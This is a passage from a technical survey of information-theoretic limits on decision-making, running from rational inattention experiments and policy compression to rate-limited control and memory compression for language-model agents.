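The one-sided test gains 0.25 in the costly repair problem with 0.311 bits, which is within about 0.00001 bits of the minimum. The balanced test, which was efficient for guessing, gains nothing in this problem. So whether a test wastes information depends on the decision, as does the ranking of the two tests.

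The curves also start differently. In the guessing problem, the first small amounts of information add an extremely large payoff per bit, so a person should always learn something, whatever fixed amount is deducted from the payoff for each bit. In the costly repair problem, even the first bits add only about 1 unit of payoff each. If the deduction is slightly larger than that, the inspector should learn nothing and leave every machine alone, while a person in the guessing problem facing the same deduction should still learn enough to be right about two-thirds of the time.

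### What a fraction of a bit means

Encoding many decisions together can bring the average down to 0.585 bits per decision, although a single decision can't be sent in a fraction of a bit. Suppose a scout sees the states of n requests and must tell the controller whether to ask, decline or assist with each. Beforehand, they agree on a list of random strings of n actions. A random action is right with probability 2/3, so a whole string is right with probability (2/3)ⁿ. If n is large, a list of slightly more than 1.5ⁿ strings almost certainly contains one with no mistakes. The scout sends that string's position in the list, which takes about n log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.585n bits.

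For 100 requests, the list would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ strings. R(D) measures only the information that passes from the state to the action, not the memory that holds the list, the payoffs and the policy. A low R(D) therefore means that a decision-maker needs to learn little about the present state, though it may still need to know a lot about the world.

A single decision usually takes more bits. Suppose the scout must help someone guess one machine's condition with 80% accuracy. Any useful message takes at least one bit, so the best they can do is share a coin toss that lands heads 60% of the time. The scout sends the answer on heads, and the receiver guesses on tails. This takes 0.6 bits on average instead of 0.278.

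Li and El Gamal put a general limit on the extra cost. They show that a single decision never requires a message longer on average than

R(D) + log₂(R(D) + 1) + 6 bits.

For one machine, this limit is 6.6 bits, which is not useful because one bit is enough to give the answer. But if we treat n machines as one large decision, the logarithm and the 6 are divided among them. For 1,000 machines at 80% accuracy, the limit is 0.292 bits per machine, close to the minimum of 0.278.

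The proof uses their "strong functional representation lemma", which shows how to produce an action with the right probabilities from a short message:

1. The sender and receiver share a random number z(a) for each action, drawn from an exponential distribution.
2. The sender sees the state s and picks the action with the smallest z(a)/P(a | s). This selects each action with probability P(a | s).
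3. Both can rank the actions by z(a)/q(a). The sender transmits only the chosen action's place in this ranking, and the receiver looks it up.

The chosen action tends to come early in the ranking unless the state makes it much more likely than usual. The average logarithm of its place therefore exceeds I(S; A) by at most about 1.5 bits, and a code that assigns shorter codewords to earlier places keeps the message short. If only the average regret matters, the two parties don't need shared random numbers, because they can use one of two fixed lists and add up to one bit to the message to identify which.

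*The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma* (Li, 2026) tightens the lemma. If I is the mutual information, the uncertainty that the message must resolve is less than I + log₂(I + 2) + 1 bits. For a policy with I = 100 bits, this bound is 107.7 bits, compared with 110.7 under the original lemma. For large I, Li reduces the excess over I + log₂ I to about 0.08 bits and proves that no bound based on I alone can be lower. *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding* (2026) gives a lower bound on the number of bits a single decision needs, and the true minimum is never more than 1.44 bits above it.

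### Rational inattention

Economists use the same mathematics to explain why people overlook facts they could easily have learned. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumed that a person's actions can depend on observations only through a channel of limited capacity. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, instead set no limit on information and assumed that a person chooses what to learn to maximize the expected payoff minus λ times the mutual information in nats. This is the problem we have just solved, with β = 1/λ.

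The solution is a version of the "logit" formula that economists often fit to data on choices, in which an option's probability grows with the exponential of its payoff. Matějka and McKay's version adds the weights q(a), which reflect what the person believed before looking. If all the options look alike beforehand, the weights are equal and the standard formula results. The theory gives a reason for the formula's shape, which economists had previously derived by assuming a particular kind of random noise in people's judgments.

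The weights lead to predictions that the standard formula doesn't make. If a copy of an option is added and people know it has the same payoff, they choose the two together no more often than they chose the original alone. Adding a different option can make an existing one more popular, because it gives people a reason to look more closely. People also have at most one posterior for each action they take, since distinguishing two situations that lead to the same action would waste information.

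Some options may have a weight of zero. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) calls the remaining options the person's "consideration set". *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Tracking Problems* (Matějka and Sims, 2011) showed that a person may use only discrete actions even when the best action varies continuously with the state. A shop that keeps returning to a few prices may therefore be saving attention rather than avoiding the cost of changing its labels.

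### Does attention cost what Shannon's formula charges?

The coding results justify counting bits when someone compresses many decisions together. A person looking at one machine isn't doing that, so the effort of looking need not be proportional to mutual information.

Mutual information also doesn't depend on how similar two states are. It assigns as many bits to telling 50 red balls from 51 as to telling 50 from 60, if the priors and the accuracy are the same. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) discusses the objection that the formula doesn't account for "perceptual distance". Another problem is that Shannon's formula assigns fewer bits to the same work when it is repeated. An inspector's first balanced test carries 0.278 bits, but an independent second one adds only 0.182 on average.

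Economists have responded by keeping the idea of optimal attention and changing the cost:

- One approach replaces entropy with another convex function of the posterior, or raises the mutual information to a power, so that attention can respond less strongly to rewards.
- Hébert and Woodford group similar states into overlapping "neighbourhoods" and add a cost for telling apart the states within each one.
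- *The Cost of Information* (2018) proposes constant marginal costs, so that running a test twice costs twice as much as running it once.
- *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) replaces mutual information with a family of related measures and works out how strongly attention responds to incentives under each.

*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) develops a test of whether choices are consistent with any cost of information at all. This helps because it tests the general idea without choosing among the many possible cost formulas.

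### Counting red balls

Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested both the general idea and Shannon's formula in four experiments. Their 2018 working paper of the same title describes the designs and results in detail. Students saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and chose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many were red. They had no time limit and could have counted the balls, so their mistakes reflected how much effort they were willing to make.

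In an experiment by Dean and Neligh, 28 people had to decide whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. A safe option paid 50 points, each of which added to the chance of winning a prize. A second option paid slightly less with 49 red balls and slightly more with 51, so looking closely was hardly worthwhile. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. When there were 51, people chose the second option 55.6% of the time, up from 28.3% before the third option was added. Models in which people have random tastes or a fixed quality of perception can't explain this increase, because in those models a new option can only take choices away from the others.

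In another experiment, 52 people earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points for identifying which of the two numbers was on the screen. If people choose their attention optimally, whatever the cost function, accuracy shouldn't fall as the reward rises. Accuracy rose from 67% to 75%, and 81% of participants showed no significant violation of this general theory. The rise is also evidence against a fixed limit on information, under which higher rewards would not improve accuracy.

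Shannon's formula did much worse. It predicts that the odds of a right answer are exp(x/λ) for a reward of x points, so multiplying the reward by 19 should raise the odds to the 19th power. The odds were 2 to 1 at 5 points and should have risen to more than 500,000 to 1 at 95 points, but they rose only to 3 to 1. Averaging over people with different values of λ can exaggerate this gap, so Dean and Neligh also compared pairs of reward levels for each person. Of 221 comparisons, 66 showed a response significantly weaker than the formula predicts and 8 a stronger one.

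The formula also predicts what happens when the prior changes. If a bit costs 0.5 in the guessing problem, the inspector should learn until the probability of a fault is 0.2 or 0.8. She should end at these same two posteriors whenever her prior lies between them. Otherwise, she should guess without looking. Many other cost functions share this prediction. Dean and Neligh tested it by varying the prior probability of one state from 0.5 to 0.85 for 54 people, with mixed results. Among those who clearly should have stopped looking, 33% to 46% always chose the likelier answer, compared with 3% to 14% of those who clearly should have kept looking. Where people should have ended at the same posteriors, only one of six comparisons showed a significant change, and only at the 10% level.

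The last experiment tested the effect of perceptual distance. Twenty-three people judged whether more than 50 balls were red, and the number of red balls had between 8 and 20 possible values. Each ball further from 50 raised the chance of a right answer by about 3 percentage points. Shannon's formula instead predicts equal accuracy for every number, because the payoffs depend only on whether the number is above 50.

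Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 5*, reports how well different costs fit the experiments on rewards and on distance together. The score, called BIC, penalizes both poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better:

| Cost of information | BIC |
|---|---|
| Shannon | 1,689 |
| Shannon with neighbourhoods | 738 |
| Power of mutual information, with neighbourhoods | 447 |
| Generalized entropy, with neighbourhoods | 421 |

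These results support the view that people choose their attention optimally in simple tasks, but not that attention has a fixed cost per bit. Other evidence suggests that people don't always choose their attention well, whatever form its cost takes. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) asked people how much they would pay to make a task easier. People would pay more when accuracy earned more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had correctly understood their own costs of attention. In *A Check for Rational Inattention*, Greg Howard (2024) used millions of online chess moves to compare the benefit of thinking longer with the harm of having less time later. Strong players balanced the two, while weak players spent too long on their moves.

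### Habits and time pressure

Psychologists have tested the part of the optimal rule that pulls choices towards frequent actions. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) had 200 people learn by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three images. Lai and Gershman call the mutual information between images and keys "policy complexity".

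One task had two conditions, presented in random order. In one, each of three images had its own right key, so the relevant information was 1.58 bits. In the other, one key was right for all three images, so the relevant information was zero, though two of the images also had a second right key. People earned more and used less complex policies in the condition with the shared key, and they preferred that key even when another key was also right. But the difference in complexity averaged only 0.2 of its standard deviation across people, so most of them didn't simply press the shared key every time.

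In another task, one image appeared in 60% of trials. When people made mistakes on the rarer images, they favoured the key that was right for the common one, though the effect was again small. In a third task, cutting the time limit from two seconds to one lowered both complexity and reward and increased the bias towards the more frequent key. The rival models that Lai and Gershman tested treat each image separately, so they predict no such bias. But a simple habit of repeating common key presses might also produce it, without any optimal tradeoff.

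In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025), people responded to six images using seven keys. Each image had one best key, and the seventh was a "safe" key that always earned a small reward. As the deadline shortened from 2 seconds to 1 and then 0.5, people used fewer bits, earned less and pressed the safe key more often. Responses were about 0.27 seconds slower for each extra bit.

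Liu and Gershman used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to calculate the most that participants could earn with the bits they used, and most participants came close to that maximum. Part of the shortfall came from people using only some of the keys. But a limit on bits can't explain why 13 participants earned an average of 0.15 or less per trial, because pressing the safe key every time would have earned 0.2 and required no information about the image.

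## Trading value against information over a sequence of actions

In a single decision, the prior fixes the probability of each state. In a sequence of decisions, actions affect which states come up, so a decision-maker can use less information by staying in situations that require little of it.

The inspector who could see a machine's condition and choose its speed faced such a choice. Suppose that full speed earns 1 a day and breaks the machine with probability 0.1, while slow running is safe and earns 0.9. If she runs it at full speed and spends a day repairing it whenever it breaks, it is faulty on one day in 11 on average. She then earns an average of 0.909 a day, and her actions carry 0.44 bits a day about the machine's state. If she always runs it slowly, she earns 0.9 and needs no information, because the machine is always sound. If information costs more than about 0.02 per bit, slow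 running is the better of these two policies. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) describes how learning agents limited to few bits likewise prefer predictable states and avoid risky behaviour that takes more bits to carry out.

Because actions affect later states, the best policy is also harder to find. In a single decision, tossing a coin between two policies never takes more bits than the average of the two, but over a sequence it can. Suppose one policy runs the machine slowly and would repair it if it were ever faulty, while another runs it at full speed even when it is faulty, so that it ends up permanently faulty. Neither policy needs any information in the long run, because the machine stays in one state. But if the inspector tosses a coin each day to choose between them, the machine keeps breaking and getting repaired, and her actions carry 0.22 bits a day. The problem is therefore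 not convex, and a search can get stuck at a policy that is only locally best.

### Value-to-go and information-to-go

In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, Tishby and Polani showed how to calculate the information needed for a whole sequence of future actions by working one step at a time, as dynamic programming does for payoffs. Their value-to-go Q(s, a) is the expected total payoff from taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards. They don't discount later payoffs, so the total has to converge, as it does in a task that ends.

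Their information-to-go J(s, a) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual probabilities of all future states and actions and those of a simple reference process. The reference draws each state independently from a distribution p̂, which they take to be uniform, and each action independently with its overall frequency q. Both probabilities are products with factors for each step, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum. Separating the next step from the rest gives

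J(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′) { log [P(s′ | s, a) / p̂(s′)] + log [π(a′ | s′) / q(a′)] + J(s′, a′) },

where the sum is over the next state s′ and the next action a′. The first logarithm measures the environment's response to the action, and the second measures the information that goes into the next decision.

To trade information against payoff, Tishby and Polani minimize F = J − βQ, which they call the "free energy". The best policy satisfies

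π(a | s) = q(a) exp(−F(s, a)) / Σ_b q(b) exp(−F(s, b)).

This is the one-decision formula with −F in place of βu, so an action's weight depends on all the payoffs and information costs that follow it. Their algorithm combines the Blahut–Arimoto steps with dynamic programming. It updates F from the recursion, the policy from F, and q by averaging the policy over the states, then repeats until nothing changes.

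An empty three-by-three grid shows what the method does when β is very high. The agent starts in the lower left corner and loses 1 for each step until it reaches the upper right. Every shortest route has two moves up and two to the right. Of the 16 sequences of four moves up or right, 6 reach the goal. If q gives "up" and "right" equal frequencies, picking one of the 6 at random takes log₂(16/6), or about 1.4 bits, while following one particular route takes 4 bits. Starting from equal frequencies, the algorithm approaches the random choice among the six. Ordinary dynamic programming does not favor this over a single fixed route, because all six are equally short.

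Tishby and Polani tested the method on a maze with the same payoffs. At low β, the agent wandered almost at random and took a long time to reach the goal. As they raised β, the agent used more information and took shorter routes.

The environment's part of information-to-go can have the odd effect of penalizing predictable results. With a uniform reference over "sound" and "faulty", running a sound machine at full speed adds 0.53 bits to this term, while repairing it or running it slowly adds a full bit because the result is certain. Minimizing information-to-go therefore favours actions with uncertain results, whereas an agent that minimizes only the information in its own decisions may favour predictable ones. Tishby and Polani left calculating the agent's part by itself to later work.

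### Does the algorithm converge?

In Tishby and Polani's experiments, the algorithm converged to a single policy for each finite β, but they deferred a proof. Tishby (2010), in *Ambiguity aversion and the role of information in decision making and planning*, announced that the problem has a unique global minimum and that the method converges, even though the problem is not convex.

Proofs of convergence exist for related problems. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, counted only the information in decisions and fixed each state's weight in advance. Holding estimates of future value fixed, they proved that alternately updating the policy and q converges, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/M after M rounds. The usual proofs do not cover the full procedure, which also updates the value estimates,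 because q depends on the policy in every state at once. Fixing q removes this obstacle. *Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in MDPs* (2016) proves convergence for a generalized dynamic-programming method that also allows for uncertainty about the transition probabilities.

Tanaka, Sandberg and Skoglund (2017), in *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, account for how the policy affects the frequency of each state. Their algorithm works forwards to calculate these frequencies, then backwards to improve the policy. They proved that it converges to a stationary point, which may not be the best policy overall.

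The approach has been used in practice despite lacking general guarantees. Leibfried and Grau-Moya trained simulated robots with a method that learns q from experience. It performed about as well as other current methods, and on a four-legged robot it outperformed soft actor-critic, a standard method that implicitly treats all actions as equally frequent.

### Why limited information can make a policy more reliable

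A policy that looks best on limited experience may owe its success to luck. Tishby argues that policies which trade value for information are robust to fluctuations in payoffs, and supports this with "PAC-Bayes" bounds from learning theory. In one standard version, payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and a randomized policy has been evaluated on m independent trials. With probability 1 − δ, its true average payoff is lower than its average in the trials by at most

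√( [D + ln(2√m/δ)] / 2m ),

where D is the divergence in nats between the policy and a reference. With 100 trials and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.17 for a policy identical to the reference and 0.28 for one with D = 10.

A policy close to the reference thus has a tighter guarantee, though not necessarily a higher payoff. The theorem also requires choosing the reference before seeing the data. It supports penalizing departures from a fixed default policy but does not directly cover an algorithm that fits q to the policy as it runs.

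### Information for acting, remembering and choosing a goal

Several quantities share the name "information" here, and a decision-maker can need much of one and none of another.

The information that passes from the present state to the action is I(Sₜ; Aₜ). Adding this up over time can count the same fact repeatedly. Suppose a coin toss sets a switch to left or right once, and someone must press the matching key on each of ten days. The daily figures add up to 10 bits, although the person learns only 1. Tanaka and colleagues avoid this by using "transfer entropy",

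Σₜ I(Sₜ; Aₜ | the previous n actions),

which is 1 bit here for any n of at least 1. They proved that the best policy then needs only the present state and those n actions. Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, instead condition on the previous state and action, and derive a recursion for the total. For the machine at full speed, this counts 0.47 bits after a day of running and none after a repair, when the inspector already knows the machine is sound. The average is 0.43 bits a day, slightly below the 0.44 bits she would need if she remembered nothing.

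The information held in memory is I(Hₜ; Mₜ), where Hₜ is the history and Mₜ is what the decision-maker keeps of it. The person who has learned which door will hide tomorrow's prize must store 1 bit overnight, even though the act of waiting carries no information. The inspector who can see the machine needs no memory, although her actions do carry information. *Bounded Planning in Passive POMDPs* (Fox and Tishby, 2012) studies agents that can store only an approximation of their belief, in problems where actions have costs but do not affect the world. Its algorithm looks for the approximation most useful for keeping costs low. A memory may also contain facts that predict nothing, such as old coin tosses. The difference between its information about the past and its information about the future, I(Hₜ; Mₜ) − I(Mₜ; future), measures this excess.

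The information about the goal G that an agent uses to choose action Aₜ, given the state Sₜ, is I(G; Aₜ | Sₜ). Van Dijk and Polani call the smallest amount that allows good performance the "relevant goal information". Suppose a visitor must reach one of four equally likely rooms by turning left or right at two junctions. The visitor needs 1 bit about the goal at each junction and none in the corridors, and so never needs the full 2 bits at once.

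### How many bits an optimal policy carries about its environment

A policy also contains information about the environment it suits, which an observer can extract without watching any particular state. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much. In an environment X with n states and m actions, they proved that the optimal policy Π satisfies

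I(X; Π) = n log₂ m bits.

The observer starts with a uniform prior over all possible transition probabilities and knows the payoff function, which depends only on the state and is not the same everywhere. The policy sees the state, has no memory and doesn't randomize. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any two policies. In each state where they choose different actions, swap the transition probabilities of those two actions. This turns every environment where one policy is optimal into one where the other is, without changing the volume of the set. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equally large share of environments.
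2. The difference between two policies' values is a smooth (analytic) function of the transition probabilities and is not zero everywhere. The environments where it is zero therefore have no volume, so ties can be ignored.
3. There are mⁿ policies, so learning which one is optimal narrows the possibilities to 1/mⁿ of the original volume. That is n log₂ m bits.

For a machine with two states and two unlabelled buttons, the result is 2 bits. If the machine earns a payoff only when it is sound, the policy shows, for each current state, which button is more likely to leave it sound, but not whether that button works 60% or 99% of the time.

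The environment determines the optimal policy, so these 2 bits are also the policy's entropy, the size of its table of actions. The theorem shows that every entry in the table is informative to someone who knows nothing about the buttons. An observer who already knows which button makes repairs would learn less. Harwood and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on an "implicit world model", but they make no claim about what form that model takes inside the agent, and a bare table is enough. Richens and colleagues instead considered agents that succeed at many goals, whose choices reveal the transition probabilities more precisely as the goals get longer. Harwood and colleagues have not yet extended their result to policies that are only nearly optimal or that lack access to the full state.

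### Merging states by copying an expert

*State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning* treats the merging of states as a compression problem. An expert demonstrates a task, and an algorithm called DIBS looks for a function φ that assigns each state to a group. It balances the size of the description against the loss from choosing actions by group:

H(φ(S)) + β E[ D( π_E(· | S) ‖ π_φ(· | φ(S)) ) ],

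where π_E is the expert's policy, π_φ is a policy that sees only the group, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

In the three-by-three grid, suppose the expert always moves right twice and then up twice. Distinguishing the four cells where it acts takes 2 bits. An agent that records only whether it has reached the last column needs 1 bit and can reproduce the expert's moves exactly. With no bits, the best imitation chooses "right" or "up" by a fair coin toss at each move and reaches the goal in four moves with probability 6/16.

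The expert supplies fixed state frequencies, so the distribution over states no longer depends on the policy being learned. But an imperfect imitator can reach states the expert never visited, where the demonstrations give no guidance. The paper's main theorem links imitation to payoff by showing that a variant of the information-bottleneck objective is an upper bound on an objective that combines compression with performance. The experiments traced this tradeoff in a grid world and extended the method to images from the Atari game Breakout.

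### Deciding how much to learn

Someone who doesn't yet know the environment can use the same theory to decide what is worth finding out. Let E be the unknown environment and χ a "learning target", such as a policy that is good enough. The learner looks for the target that minimizes

I(E; χ), subject to an expected regret of at most D.

Suppose a city has a million restaurants, with independent qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Identifying the best one takes about 20 bits, and a diner would have to try nearly all of them to be sure. If the diner instead goes down a list and stops at the first restaurant with a quality above 0.95, the choice takes 5.7 bits and 20 visits on average, and the expected regret is about 0.025. Choosing at random among all the restaurants above 0.95 would lower the information to 4.3 bits. A learner that aims for the best option keeps exploring even when the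 remaining improvement is trivial.

*Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this idea to neural networks. In its experiments, one algorithm could be set to aim for a wide range of good-enough solutions, and its performance varied accordingly.

### Using regret to decide what an agent's memory keeps

Agents built on language models accumulate long histories of conversations and actions, and usually have to compress them. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) argues that shortening prompts, trimming a model's internal cache and summarizing past sessions are all rate-distortion problems. Current methods mostly keep what is recent or what the model attended to, so they discard facts needed to answer later questions.

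*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) uses regret instead. For a given question, histories can share a memory state if one answer has regret of at most ε after every one of them, however different the histories look. If no two of N histories can share a state, a memory that must keep regret within ε every time needs at least log₂ N bits. Limiting only the average regret can require fewer bits, as it can for a single decision.

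Finding the best way to sort histories into K memory states is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. The paper's algorithm, DeMem, starts with coarse groups and splits one only when the evidence shows that two of its histories require different answers. The proven limit on its regret includes a term for having only K states, which grows with the number of decisions, and a term for learning, which grows roughly with the square root of that number. It also includes a term for testing each distinct history repeatedly. If nearly every history is new, as in real conversations, the testing term grows as fast as the number of decisions and the limit guarantees little. For its language-model tests, the paper replaces the repeated trials with a check for conflicting answers.

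On LoCoMo, a set of questions about very long conversations, these were the average scores with two small OpenAI models:

| Memory method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 0.681 | 0.763 |
| Standard retrieval by similarity | 0.637 | 0.693 |
| Mnemis, the best rival | 0.888 | 0.906 |
| DeMem | 0.911 | 0.920 |

The lead over Mnemis is smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.04. The evidence is clearer that similarity poorly predicts which histories can share a memory, since its correlation with whether two histories called for compatible evidence was only 0.10. With the same budget, retrieval by description found 66% of the relevant evidence and DeMem found 83%.

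DeMem chooses a memory state after seeing the question, so its budget limits the information that reaches the decision, not the information the system stores. Suppose a history settles ten independent yes-or-no facts and the next question will concern one of them. Once the question is known, 1 bit is enough. An agent that must compress the history beforehand needs all 10 bits to be sure of answering correctly, for the same reason that a decision-maker facing unknown payoffs needs a sufficient statistic. Long-running agents compress their memories this way many times, and Colaco and Lahjouji point out that researchers have rarely measured the effect of repeated compression.

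## Controlling a system through a limited channel

An engineer may be unable to choose how much information a controller gets. For example, a drone's sensors may share a crowded radio link with other devices, so only a few bits reach the controller at each step. If errors in the system grow on their own, too few bits can make the system impossible to control, rather than just lowering the payoff somewhat.

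### How much a bit of information can reduce uncertainty

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked how much feedback can reduce uncertainty about a system's state. "Open-loop" control acts without observing the state, like a throttle left in one position. "Closed-loop" control chooses the action C after observing the state X. If X′ is the state after the action, then

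H(X) − H(X′) ≤ Δ + I(X; C),

where Δ is the largest reduction in entropy that any action can achieve without observation. Each bit the controller gathers therefore lowers the entropy by at most one bit more than open-loop control could.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can either flip it or leave it. Neither action alone reduces the uncertainty, so Δ is 0. A controller that sees the switch can flip it whenever it is on, so it gathers 1 bit and lowers the entropy by 1 bit. If its sensor is wrong 20% of the time, it gathers 0.278 bits. The switch then ends up on with probability 0.2, leaving 0.722 bits of entropy, so the reduction again equals the information gathered. But if the switch starts on with probability 0.1, acting on the same sensor's readings raises the entropy from 0.469 to 0.722 bits, and the controller would do better to ignore them.

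Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proved the limit by treating a closed-loop controller as an open-loop one that starts from the posterior. The controller's action lowers the entropy of that posterior by at most Δ, so on average H(X′ | C) is at least H(X | C) − Δ. Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about X′, so H(X′) is also at least H(X | C) − Δ. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the limit.

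This proof requires Δ to be the maximum over all starting probabilities, not just the actual ones. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four cups. One action tips cup 2 into cup 1. The other first swaps cups 1 and 2 with cups 3 and 4, then tips cup 2 into cup 1. Without observation, either action lowers the entropy by 0.5 bits. A controller that learns which pair of cups holds the ball can always get it into cup 1, so it lowers the entropy by 2 bits using 1 bit of information. The limit still holds because Δ is 1. If the ball is equally likely to be in cup 1 or cup 2, tipping cup 2 into cup 1 lowers the entropy by 1 bit.

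Touchette and Lloyd describe reducing entropy as necessary but not sufficient for control. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to convex costs.

In a chaotic system, Δ can be negative because every action spreads the possible states further apart. If even the best action doubles their range, Δ is −1, and the controller must gather at least 1 bit at every step to stop the uncertainty from growing.

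### The data-rate theorem

Consider a balancing robot whose tilt x doubles at each step unless a motor corrects it. The motor adds a push u, and a disturbance w between −0.5 and 0.5 also acts on the robot:

xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + uₜ + wₜ.

Suppose the controller knows that the tilt lies in an interval of width L. A one-bit message can identify which half of the interval contains the tilt, reducing the width to L/2. The tilt then doubles, which restores the width to L, and the disturbance adds 1. The push moves the interval without narrowing it, so the width grows by 1 at every step.

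| Possible messages per step | Bits | Width after one step | Width settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | L + 1 | Never settles |
| 3 | 1.58 | 2L/3 + 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | L/2 + 1 | 2 |

The average only needs to be slightly above 1 bit per step. If the sensor sends one bit for nine steps and two bits on the tenth, the width rises from 11 to 20 and then falls back to 11.

No code can keep the tilt bounded indefinitely with less than 1 bit per step. If two starting tilts lead to the same sequence of messages, the controller makes the same pushes in both cases, so without disturbances the gap between the tilts doubles at every step. For all tilts to be within an interval of width d after t steps, starting tilts that share a message sequence must therefore lie within d/2ᵗ of each other. A starting interval of width L then needs at least 2ᵗL/d sequences, which takes at least 1 + (1/t) log₂(L/d)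 bits per step. This bound approaches 1 as t grows.

A system with several variables has several growth factors, which are the magnitudes |λᵢ| of the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes its motion. The data-rate theorem requires

R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|, summed over the factors above 1,

where R is the number of bits per step. With factors of 2, 1.2 and 0.3, the minimum is 1 + 0.26 = 1.26 bits. The third factor adds nothing because errors in that direction shrink without any help. Kostina and Hassibi (2016), in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control*, credit Tatikonda and Mitter with the result for several variables and bounded disturbances. Nair and Evans showed that the same condition applies when disturbances are unbounded and the goal is to keep the mean squared state finite.

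A high average rate is not enough to stabilize a system over an unreliable channel. Suppose a link loses each message with probability p, but the messages that arrive can be any length. A run of n losses has probability pⁿ and multiplies the robot's squared error by 4ⁿ, so the mean squared tilt stays finite only if p is below 1/4. *Data Rate Limitations for Stabilization of Uncertain Systems over Lossy Channels* (Okano and Ishii, 2012) describes how the tolerable loss rate depends on the product of the unstable growth factors. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* (Sahai and Mitter, 2006) shows that with many noisy channels, large errors remain fairly common even when the system is stable, because the probability of an error above m can fall no faster than a power of m.

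### The cost of precise control

Stability guarantees only that errors stay limited, so an engineer will usually want to know how many bits a given level of performance requires. Suppose the robot's growth factor is a, its disturbances follow a bell curve with variance σ², and the aim is to keep the mean squared tilt at b. Pushes cost nothing. We can find the minimum rate by following the controller's uncertainty through one step:

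1. The previous push cancelled everything the controller could predict, so just before a message its uncertainty about the tilt has variance b.
2. A message reduces this variance to D. For a bell curve, that takes at least ½ log₂(b/D) bits.
3. The controller cancels the part of the next tilt that it can now predict. The remaining error grows by a factor of a and the disturbance is added, so b = a²D + σ².
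4. Therefore D = (b − σ²)/a², and substituting this into step 2 gives

R(b) = log₂ |a| + ½ log₂ [b / (b − σ²)].

For a = 2 and σ² = 1, the formula gives:

| Mean squared tilt | Minimum bits per step |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 1.50 |
| 1.25 | 2.16 |
| 1.01 | 4.33 |

The first term is the minimum information needed for stability, and the second is the extra information needed to control the tilt more precisely. Even unlimited information can't bring the mean squared tilt below 1, because each disturbance arrives after the controller has chosen its push.

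Kostina and Hassibi proved a lower bound of the same form for systems with several variables, costly actions and disturbances that don't follow a bell curve. For one variable and free pushes, it is

log₂ |a| + ½ log₂ [1 + N/(b − σ²)],

where N is the "entropy power" of the disturbance, meaning the variance of a bell curve with the same entropy. If the robot's disturbances are uniformly distributed with variance 1, N is 0.70, and a mean squared tilt of 2 requires at least 1.38 bits instead of 1.50.

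### Directed information

The mutual information between a controller's actions and the system's states can greatly overstate how much the controller learns over many steps, because the actions also affect the states. Suppose someone tosses a coin each evening to decide how to set a switch, without looking at the switch's current position. The records of the person's actions and the switch's positions have about 1 bit of mutual information per day, although no information passes from the switch to the person.

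Directed information counts only what flows from the states to the actions:

I(Xⁿ → Uⁿ) = Σₜ I(X₁, …, Xₜ; Uₜ | U₁, …, Uₜ₋₁).

Each term is the information that the current action gives about past and present states beyond what earlier actions gave. In the switch example, every term is zero. The rest of the mutual information flows from actions to later states. *Communication over LQG Control Systems* (2025) examines how someone could use this flow to send messages.

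Directed information is a lower bound on the bits a channel must carry. The controller's actions depend on the states only through the messages it has received, so the directed information summed over all steps is at most the entropy of the message sequence. That entropy is at most the average total length of the messages, provided the code lets the receiver tell where each message ends.

Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter (2015), in *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information*, found the least directed information for linear systems with bell-curve noise and a quadratic cost. The best design has three parts. A "virtual sensor" measures selected combinations of the state variables and deliberately adds noise. A Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking such a system, combines these measurements into an estimate. The controller then treats the estimate as the true state, as the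 separation principle allows. The virtual sensor can be a program with access to the full state.

To design the sensor, Tanaka and colleagues choose how much uncertainty to leave in each direction. They minimize the information rate subject to a limit on the cost and the requirement that a measurement can't increase uncertainty. This is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimization over matrices that computers can solve efficiently. They tried it on a randomly generated system with four state variables:

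| Target cost | Minimum bits per step | Combinations measured |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 6.133 | 3 |
| 40 | 3.266 | 2 |
| 80 | 1.602 | 1 |

Stability alone requires 1.169 bits. As the target loosens, the best controller stops measuring some combinations instead of measuring all of them less precisely.

### How close practical codes come

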